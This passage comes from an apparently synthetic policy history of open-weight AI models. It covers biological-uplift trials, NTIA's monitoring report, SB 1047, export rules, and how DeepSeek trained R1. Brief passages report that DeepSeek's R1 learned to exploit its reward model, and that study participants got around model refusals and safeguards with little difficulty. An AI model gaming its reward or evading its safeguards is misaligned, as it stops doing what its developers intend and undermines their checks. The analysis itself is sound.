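A p-value of 0.64 means that chance alone would often produce a difference this large. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

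Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models of the time could assist with, but acknowledged that they had not measured how far beyond. With only 12 teams, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the models might have improved the plans by nearly 0.8 points. Even with that improvement, the average plan would have been well short of workable. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes a much broader conclusion from the study's publication, that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group, but the data can't support that conclusion for models in general.

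The skills of the team made more difference than the model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with unusual backgrounds. Two had little knowledge of biology or AI, and finished last and third from last despite having a model. The remaining team, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's refusals, earned the highest score, 5.24, but judging by its chat logs, it owed this to careful reading of academic papers. Its plan also skipped the formal group review, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

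The RAND study tested models with their refusals in place, which limited its relevance to the debate about open weights, because a person with downloaded weights could have removed the refusals first. Model A refused so many detailed questions that its teams mostly went back to Google. Model B answered more freely, but its teams still lost time getting past its refusals and checking its answers. The MIT group had tested an altered model but, unlike RAND, had no control group.

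### Marginal risk in six steps

In February 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor joined 23 others, some of them from organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face, to propose a general method for settling such disputes. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divided the assessment of marginal risk into six steps, and allowed comparison with closed models as well as with older technology. One of the cases they worked through was the use of image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent:

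| Step | What the analyst asks | Answer for sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat identification | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Individuals and online groups target public figures and people they know |
| 2. Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | People had long used Photoshop and face-swapping; one bot had made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Existing defences | What limits the harm already? | Websites can take images down, but the software has spread widely |
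| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | Non-experts can use models fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and there are known victims |
| 5. Ease of defence | Can new defences deal with the addition? | Nobody can recall models that run on a phone, but authorities can act against specially adapted models and against distribution |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What does the answer depend on? | People will go on misusing models already released, even if later ones have better safeguards |

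"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" rated the marginal risk of open models as considerable for non-consensual intimate imagery. For finding software flaws automatically, it rated the risk as low in early 2024, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. The low rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not change the balance dramatically. Both assumptions need checking again with each generation of models.

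Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. They said the MIT exercise described its threat but did not establish the existing risk or provide evidence of marginal risk. They judged the incomplete studies insufficient on their own to show that open models made society less safe, but did not call them wrong. They also noted that the information on biological weapons was already public and that two recent studies, including one by RAND, had found no significant advantage from using a model.

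The framework improved the debate, mainly because it made people state what they were comparing a model with. The US Commerce Department adopted the concept of marginal risk in its report on open weights later in 2024, and developers have since used it to justify releases. Kapoor and colleagues were fairly open about the framework's limits. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, and they excluded what they called speculative scenarios of AI takeover. The framework therefore gives a more careful estimate of misuse risk but can't help anyone decide whether misuse or misalignment is the greater concern.

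Seger and colleagues had also wanted rigorous risk assessments before release, but they expected those assessments to find different things than Kapoor and colleagues did. Publishing the code of ordinary software tends to help defenders, who find and fix the flaws. Seger and colleagues argued that releasing the weights of powerful AI models might instead help attackers, who can then remove safeguards, train in new abilities and learn more about a model's weaknesses. They also argued that defenders need much more time and money to study those weaknesses, and that the fixes are often difficult.

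While evidence was missing, Seger and colleagues preferred that developers widen access in stages and publish the weights once society was better able to cope. A developer that waits can still publish later, but if missing evidence always justified delay, no model would ever qualify for release. Delay also disadvantages researchers and small companies. The two groups hardly disagreed about Llama 2 itself, since neither claimed that it was too dangerous to publish.

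### Novices in a real laboratory

The experiments of 2023 and 2024 tested what people could find out or plan, but not whether they could do the laboratory work. RAND itself later published a much more pessimistic paper. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued from examples of model behaviour that AI could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons, but they did not run a controlled trial.

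The research group Active Site ran a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' extra safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus, without being taught how to do them. The staff who marked the results did not know who had used AI.

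Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. However, people with AI had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, and more of them got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the people with AI found AI less helpful as the weeks went by.

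Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core sequence. They therefore combined the results from all the tasks after the fact. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 tripled a novice's chances, but they may have doubled them or provided no benefit.

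The benefit was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models from about the same period were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study was smaller, with 57 participants, only ten of whom did the written and multiple-choice tests, but even the low end of its range, 2.63, is a large effect. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide.

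A lack of practical skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach, may explain only part of the gap between the two studies. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the laboratory trial's transcripts and notebooks. They looked at a task whose first step was to choose the right materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The trial had recorded 56 people with AI as choosing correctly, but many of them had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 finally used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

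Many of the failures therefore came from bad advice, which better models can correct. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team found, and cope better with badly written questions. They suggest that a trial with newer models could find more uplift. That is plausible, but novices with correct advice can still fail to complete an experiment, and the team did not test new novices in a laboratory.

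The null result of 2025 is good evidence against the claim that the AI models of that summer could turn ordinary beginners into competent virus-makers within eight weeks. It is weaker evidence against the early end of Amodei's forecast, since the trial took place two years after he made it. It provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating it as a worst-case estimate. The trial used closed models, but open ones have caught up since. If open models trail by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, anyone can now download a model more capable than those the novices used.

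The advantage of keeping a model closed also depends on how well its safeguards work. Nearly 90% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. If closed models' safeguards are that easy to get past, publishing the weights adds less risk than the MIT exercise suggested, though a company can still tighten a closed model's filters or ban a customer.

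1a3orn's blocker principle remains the hardest part to test. Jia, Bostock and Mak, writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills and that biosecurity experts rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience. If they are right, the main remaining obstacles are getting the materials and a place to work, both of which Hong and colleagues provided to their novices.

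## The American decision to monitor open weights, 2023 to 2025

While researchers argued over the evidence on biological weapons, the US government had to decide whether to restrict the publication of powerful models. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed on 30 October, left the question open. Section 4.6 acknowledged that published weights could greatly help innovation but also let people remove a model's safeguards. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and advise the president. The department passed the work to NTIA, its telecommunications agency.

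The clause applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as versatile models with at least tens of billions of weights that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A separate clause required companies to notify the government of any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and both thresholds later caused problems.

### What commenters told NTIA

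NTIA asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332. Commenters generally agreed that it should judge open models by their marginal risk, but disagreed about whether to restrict them. In NTIA's summary, supporters of restriction wanted to keep models trained on biological data away from terrorists and stop rival states from building on American work. Opponents expected restrictions to hamper safety research and drive investment abroad, while other countries kept publishing. Some also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held that it protects open-source software.

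OpenAI took a position between the two. It wanted developers to test any model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars for catastrophic risks, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. Cheaper models would be exempt, because the tests could use up much of a small developer's budget and such models seemed unlikely to be very dangerous. OpenAI also wanted developers of open models to fine-tune them as a malicious user might, and then test the result.

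OpenAI did not think the missing safeguards mattered much yet, because it rated even its own best models as not especially risky. It suggested that if a later model proved severely dangerous, society might have to prepare before anyone could safely publish the weights. For example, the developer could warn the operators of power grids and hospitals and give them early access, much as security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the vendor has fixed it.

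NTIA was less persuaded by OpenAI's best example, the state-backed hackers OpenAI had caught using its models. NTIA pointed out that these hackers had chosen a closed service when they could have downloaded an open model. That is a fair point about 2024, when closed models were clearly better, but it would be weaker once open models caught up.

### Why NTIA chose to monitor

NTIA's report, published on 30 July 2024, counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with a closed model. It had to exceed the risk from smaller models and from other technology, such as search engines. And it had to come from future releases and go beyond the risk from models people could already download, because a restriction could do little about those models. NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe open model did not make it wise to publish another.

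It then considered a long list of possible harms and benefits. These four harms were among the most serious:

| Danger | What published weights might add | NTIA's view in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | An assistant that people can train on specialist data without the developer's knowledge | No model yet helped more than the internet, but future ones might |
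| Cyberattacks | Cheaper phishing, malware and searches for software flaws | Unclear, with phishing perhaps the largest near-term addition |
| Military use by rival states | Advanced models for countries that US chip controls are meant to hold back | Unknown, and likely to differ by country |
| Sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults | Image generators that users can adapt to depict a particular person | Already happening |

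The evidence was strongest for the sexual images. But people made these images with models that had far fewer than 10 billion weights. Such models were too small to meet the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, so a restriction on that category would not have applied to them.

NTIA recognised a difficulty with the third test. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, and their results reveal little about the next model. Evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model's weights might therefore arrive only after somebody had published them, when it was too late.

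NTIA considered three policies: restricting publication, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and argued that a ban would make the missing evidence harder to collect. It therefore recommended monitoring. Officials would test the leading closed models, because open models were likely to match them within months or years, and would track the length of that lag, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway".

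Under NTIA's plan, the government would choose warning signs for each risk, including unlikely ones, set a threshold for each sign, and decide in advance how it might respond. It could restrict weights once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Restrictions would range from letting the public use a model only through a hosted service to forbidding public access. NTIA also wanted officials to consider whether other measures, such as controlling the physical materials for a weapon, would be more effective.

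The plan was a sensible answer to the problem of late evidence, because officials would see a dangerous ability in a closed model before an open model acquired it. The Open Technology Institute welcomed the general approach in New America's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024). But the plan needed people to carry it out, and NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. The plan also left thresholds for later, so nobody could say which test result would lead to a restriction.

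NTIA wrote very little about loss of control. It repeated the executive order's definition, which mentions the evasion of human control, but its chapter on public safety assessed only weapons and cyberattacks. Elsewhere it wrote that open models would probably help researchers with future alignment problems, and that malicious users might make powerful systems harder to control. It asked whether the benefits of open weights for safety research outweighed the "new misuse or control risks" they created, but did not answer.

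NTIA's method partly explains this. Its chapter on harms to society used a definition of marginal risk that covers only intentional misuse. The first of its three tests also excludes any danger that is equally great in a closed model, and a misaligned model may be dangerous whether or not its weights are public. A reader could reasonably conclude that NTIA had found no reason to treat open models differently because of loss of control, but not that it had examined that risk and found it unlikely.

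### Llama 3.1 405B and Zuckerberg's argument

On 23 July 2024, a week before NTIA's report came out, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. The model was nearly six times the size of the largest Llama 2, and Meta presented it as the first open model to rival the best closed ones. Its 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so most users had to rent data-centre chips or pay a company that hosted the model. OpenAI had released GPT-4 sixteen months earlier. If Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4, as Meta's benchmark results indicated, policymakers had had at most those sixteen months to prepare for open models with GPT-4's abilities.

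Meta had checked for marginal risk much as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had recommended. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a study that asked pairs of people to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with only the internet and others with Llama 3 as well. Meta's researchers found no significant benefit from the model, and they got a similar result when 62 Meta employees attempted simulated cyberattacks. Both studies were small, which was also the main limit of RAND's experiment.

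On the day of the release, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, comparing Llama to Linux, the free operating system that eventually displaced many companies' own versions of Unix. He wrote that customers wanted to adapt models, keep their data private and avoid dependence on one supplier. He also openly gave Meta's own reasons. The company did not make its money by selling access to models, and after years under Apple's rules for phone apps, it did not want to depend on a competitor's AI.

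In his argument about safety, he separated unintentional from intentional harm. Unintentional harm included bad medical advice and the more distant worry that a model might copy itself or pursue a goal at humanity's expense. He thought open models would be safer in this respect because more people could examine them. Seger and colleagues' doubts about comparing models with ordinary software apply to this argument, but it does hold for safety research that requires the weights.

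On intentional harm, he argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep criminals in check. This is plausible for fraud and hacking, where a bank can run the same model as a thief on many more machines, but much less persuasive for biological weapons, because computing power does not by itself produce vaccines or hospital beds. He expected Chinese spies to steal closed models anyway, since the files fit on a portable drive and most technology companies guarded them poorly. He concluded that closing American models would mainly deprive start-ups, universities and small businesses of them.

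### California's SB 1047

The most serious American attempt to put legal duties on developers was SB 1047, a California bill that Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In its later versions, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write and follow a safety plan, test for the ability to cause "critical harm", and be able to shut the model down.

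Wiener's bill defined critical harm to include mass deaths from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a crime. The bill therefore treated misalignment alongside misuse, which NTIA's report had not done.

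Developers of open models objected first to the shutdown duty, because they could not switch off copies on other people's computers. They also feared being held responsible for changes that strangers made to their models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would discourage companies from sharing models and so deprive academic researchers of them.

In response, legislators limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's own control. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, and used enough computing power, would take over responsibility for the result. In August, legislators dropped the planned regulatory agency and the criminal penalties, and lowered the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care".

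The second objection still applied after these changes. A developer would still have had to take reasonable care that cheaply altered copies did not cause a catastrophe. No drafting could have avoided this conflict, because an open release allows such alterations. But the bill did not require developers to guarantee that no catastrophe would occur. It also took a form of marginal risk into account by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere. Its threshold was also high. Meta had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, less than 40% of the threshold.

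The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His main criticism was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. As an example of how quickly size limits go out of date, NTIA had noted that Llama 3 8B, which was too small for the executive order's definition, outperformed the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several benchmarks. This is an argument for a better threshold, however, and open-weight developers would probably not have welcomed a law that also covered smaller models. A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

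The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, but not from the rules on copyright and training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which by default include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, such as Llama 3.1 405B.

### The export rule and its exemption

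In its last week in office, the Biden administration restricted exports of model weights, but only those of closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, set out the policy in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A company would need a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 partners. The bureau imposed similar controls on the chips used to train such models.

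The bureau's reasons concerned misuse and military rivalry. It cited weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the use of AI by foreign armed forces. It quoted a warning in a presidential memorandum that poorly protected AI systems could cause harm without malicious intent, but did not develop the point. The bureau also hoped that a slower spread would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before the weights were available worldwide.

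The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that "consistent with its general practice" it would not require a licence for open models, and cited NTIA's report. American export rules have long exempted published information. The bureau judged that the economic and social benefits of unlicensed publication outweighed the risks for the time being.

The result looks strange beside the security rules for foreign data centres that wanted to import large numbers of American chips. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, required these centres to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines in windowless rooms. Operators also had to limit how fast data could leave, so that nobody could slowly copy the weights out. Yet the same conditions end by stating that they do not prevent the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or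 code". The government was trying to stop theft, but developers remained free to publish their weights, which would make them available to the likely thieves as well.

Published models also determined which closed ones needed a licence. The starting threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, but the bureau did not control a closed model that had taken fewer operations than the largest published one. A closed model trained with C operations was therefore subject to control only if

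C ≥ max(10²⁶, C_open),

where C_open is the number of operations behind the largest published model. Suppose a company had a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It would need a licence to export the weights until somebody published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶, and after that it would not. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's commentary, describes this as letting the scale "float upwards".

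Guarding a closed model made little sense if foreigners could download a better one. However, the formula measured the computing used in training rather than the model's capability, although another law firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarised the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. If a developer found a cheaper way to train and published a model as good as the closed ones, the threshold would not move. Within days, DeepSeek made that possibility hard to ignore. The formula also let a foreign company loosen American controls by publishing a model trained with enough computing.

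The rule never had much practical effect. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. On 13 May, two days before most companies had to comply with the export rule, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The department had not completed the legal steps for repeal, although people often describe the announcement as one. It sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

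In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, decided that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a new rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the original rule was still in force and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it. In late August, the online federal code (eCFR) still included one of the original rule's provisions, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*.

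### Restrictions on closed models in 2026

The Trump administration promoted open weights in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, even though some members of Congress had proposed new restrictions in response to DeepSeek. In 2026, the administration applied export controls to closed models instead. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a directive of 12 June that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all its customers. The government could not have cut off access this way if the models' weights had been published.

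Tech Policy Press reports that the administration's voluntary safety review of new models also appears to leave out open weights, and attributes this partly to lobbying by the chip company Nvidia and a start-up association. Forkast reports that officials might reconsider as the technology advances, but that the review framework includes a statement that it does not restrict open models after their release.

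The omission matters less if officials use the review as NTIA intended, as an early warning of what open models will soon be able to do. But they would have to act before an open model gained those capabilities. By Epoch AI's estimate of the delay in 2026, they would have about four months, less than half the time NTIA took to write its report.

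## DeepSeek's V3 and R1, 2024 to 2025

The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 used the amount of computing in a closed model's training to decide whether to guard it. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published V3, which made that measure a poor guide. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model built on V3. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had released an early version of its own reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but kept the weights private and hid the full written reasoning from users.

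DeepSeek let everyone read R1's reasoning and released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows people to use, alter and sell the model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that DeepSeek kept its training data private, though it described its methods in more detail than most companies do.

### A large model that needed little computing

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture of experts, a model with many small sub-networks and a selector that sends each token to a few of them. Anyone who runs V3 must store all the weights, but the computation for each token depends on the 37 billion in use.

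A common rule of thumb puts the number of training operations at six times the active weights times the tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

V3's training compute was less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, about a third of the European Union's default threshold for systemic risk, and a thirtieth of the American export threshold. Yet the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reported that V3 beat other open models and performed comparably to two leading closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

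DeepSeek made other savings by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster and takes less memory, and by arranging the work so that chips could exchange data while they calculated. Exchanging data this way mattered because DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which had slower connections between chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China to comply with American export rules.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

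In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. DeepSeek applied this to problems whose answers a program can check. The program compared final answers in mathematics with the known ones and ran code against a set of tests. Nobody had to grade the model's reasoning or write out solutions for it to copy.

DeepSeek first tried the method on V3's base version, which had no fine-tuning at all, and called the result R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each question and the program gave each answer a reward, r. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then calculated how much better or worse each answer was than the others in its group:

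A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets A ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one A ≈ −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far one step can change the model. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the group provides no signal, so the questions have to be ones the model answers correctly only some of the time. GRPO takes less computation than PPO, an older algorithm that needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well each answer is going.

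R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and it began to check its own steps, though DeepSeek had not told it to. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek called one passage of this self-checking an "aha moment". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less surprised, writing in *On DeepSeek's r1* that the usual problem-solving strategies appear throughout the text such models learn from. DeepSeek's paper largely supports him, since it reports that V3's training text contained a great deal of mathematical and programming reasoning. Some of the web pages in that text also contained answers from OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include deliberately.

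R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained a model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate solutions to many problems, kept about 600,000 correct ones, and added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. After fine-tuning a model on this collection, DeepSeek ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

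No program can check whether an answer is helpful, so for that round DeepSeek trained another model, called a reward model, to score helpfulness. If training went on too long, R1 learned to exploit the reward model, and its scores kept rising while its programming got worse. DeepSeek therefore used the reward model only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. This is a mild case of misalignment, because R1 learned to maximize the score instead of doing what its developers wanted.

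The scores that DeepSeek published show where the training helped. Those for o1 come from OpenAI.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

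R1 improved most on problems like those it had practised, and much less on factual questions. This suggests that its training method would help hackers more than people trying to grow a virus, because a program can check whether a hack works, while checking whether a virus has grown requires a laboratory.

DeepSeek also used R1's solutions to train six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, based on Meta's Llama and the Chinese company Alibaba's open Qwen models. This method, distillation, had also produced the imitations of ChatGPT that Gudibande and colleagues found disappointing in 2023. It worked better here partly because the examples contained the steps as well as the answers and DeepSeek could discard wrong solutions. The 32-billion-weight version takes up 32 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight and fits on an expensive laptop. Mowshowitz quotes a developer who ran even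 the full R1, heavily compressed, on two high-end Mac desktops.

### What $5.6 million and $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek calculated its cost figures for V3 and R1 by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It published the V3 figure with the model in December 2024 and the R1 figure in a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025.

| | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 hours | 101,000 hours for R1-Zero |
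| Other stages | 119,000 hours to handle longer texts, 5,000 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 hours to create fine-tuning examples, 41,000 for R1 itself |
| Total | 2,788,000 hours | 147,000 hours |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $5.576 million | $294,000 |
| Left out | Earlier research and trial runs, staff, collecting data, buying chips | V3, trial runs on a model with 30 billion weights, staff and annotators, the six distilled models, buying chips |

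The arithmetic is consistent, since DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for about 198 hours, which makes 101,000 chip-hours. But the dollar cost depends on the assumed price of a chip-hour, and at $3 V3 would have cost $8.4 million.

DeepSeek stated that the V3 figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers ignored this. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* repeated an estimate that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. That estimate compares the cost of DeepSeek's final training run with looser estimates for other companies' models. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an earlier model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours listed for that stage of training probably do not include training the earlier model.

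Leaving V3 out of R1's cost figure is more misleading, because R1 could not exist without it. The two training runs together cost about $5.9 million, and the reasoning training accounts for 5% of that. This share is the most important number for judging releases, because it shows that once a company has published a strong base model, somebody else can add a major new ability for a few hundred thousand dollars. Testing V3 for dangerous abilities in December 2024 would have revealed little about what the same weights could do a month later, after reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz summarized the point in a heading, "v3 Implies r1".

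Academic groups soon made cheap reasoning models too. DeepScaleR, from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, took a reported 3,800 hours on A100 chips and cost about $4,500, according to a comparison in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026). As with Alpaca two years earlier, the price covered only the last and cheapest step. The group started from the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models. Alibaba had paid to train the Qwen model underneath it, and DeepSeek had paid for V3, R1 and the distillation. The 2026 paper's full title calls reinforcement learning "Sparse Policy Selection, Not Capability Learning", meaning that it mostly selects among things the base model can already do. If so, a strong starting model matters even more than the low budgets suggest.

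R1 was also cheap to use. Mowshowitz put its price at about $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. He still considered o1 slightly better. The price difference mattered more than usual because reasoning models generate so many tokens before they answer.

### Amodei's essay and the argument about chips

Investors sold Nvidia shares in response to R1, and the price fell about 17% in a day. They reasoned that companies would buy fewer chips if strong models needed so little computing. Many people also concluded that American export controls on chips had failed. Within days, Dario Amodei disputed both conclusions in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that V3 was roughly what anyone following the industry should have expected.

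He estimated that the cost of training a model of fixed quality was falling about fourfold each year. The American models that V3 resembled were nine to twelve months old, so a model of the same quality should have become three to four times cheaper to train. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two in computing, so a training cost about eight times lower would be "on trend". Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it spent $40 million, for example, V3's cost on this trend would be $5 million, close to what DeepSeek reported.

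Amodei had an interest in playing down a competitor, and he did not give Sonnet's exact cost. His trend is also steeper than the factor of about 2.8 a year implied by the earlier estimate for GPT-3. But his central point, that DeepSeek had made good progress along a curve other companies were already following, holds even at the lower rate. DeepSeek's total spending was also far larger than the headline figure. Amodei cited reports that it had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion.

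He was also right that making R1 from V3 had probably been very cheap, which he wrote in January, eight months before DeepSeek published the $294,000 figure. He explained that companies had only just begun to spend on this kind of reinforcement learning, so spending $1 million instead of $100,000 still produced a huge improvement. Several companies could therefore make good reasoning models for the moment, but he expected this to change quickly as spending rose to hundreds of millions of dollars.

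The rest of the essay is about China. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips. If China could get the chips, both it and the United States would have such systems, and he feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses. The United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead if China could not get them, so he wanted stricter controls on chips. He did not discuss terrorists or criminals who might download R1, or the chance that an AI system would escape human control.

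Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use computing more efficiently. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) called for smarter controls. The H800's slow connections between chips do seem to have shaped V3's engineering, since DeepSeek put so much effort into communication between them. But that is weak evidence that DeepSeek would have made less progress with better chips. Amodei also pointed out that the company was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals.

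In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe. If the two countries were level, he thought, neither could risk slowing down. He mentioned both biological attacks by individuals and "the autonomous dangers of the systems themselves". On this view, R1 made misalignment harder to deal with because it shortened the American lead, and it would have done so even if DeepSeek had kept the weights private.

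He called the availability of the weights mostly "a red herring" and said the model's strength was what mattered. He did not want China to get a very powerful model through either theft or publication, but neither concerned him if the model was weak. This is reasonable for a rival state, which can steal weights or train its own model. It is much less persuasive for a small group that can do neither, because publication may be the only way it will ever get a strong model.

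### Washington's response

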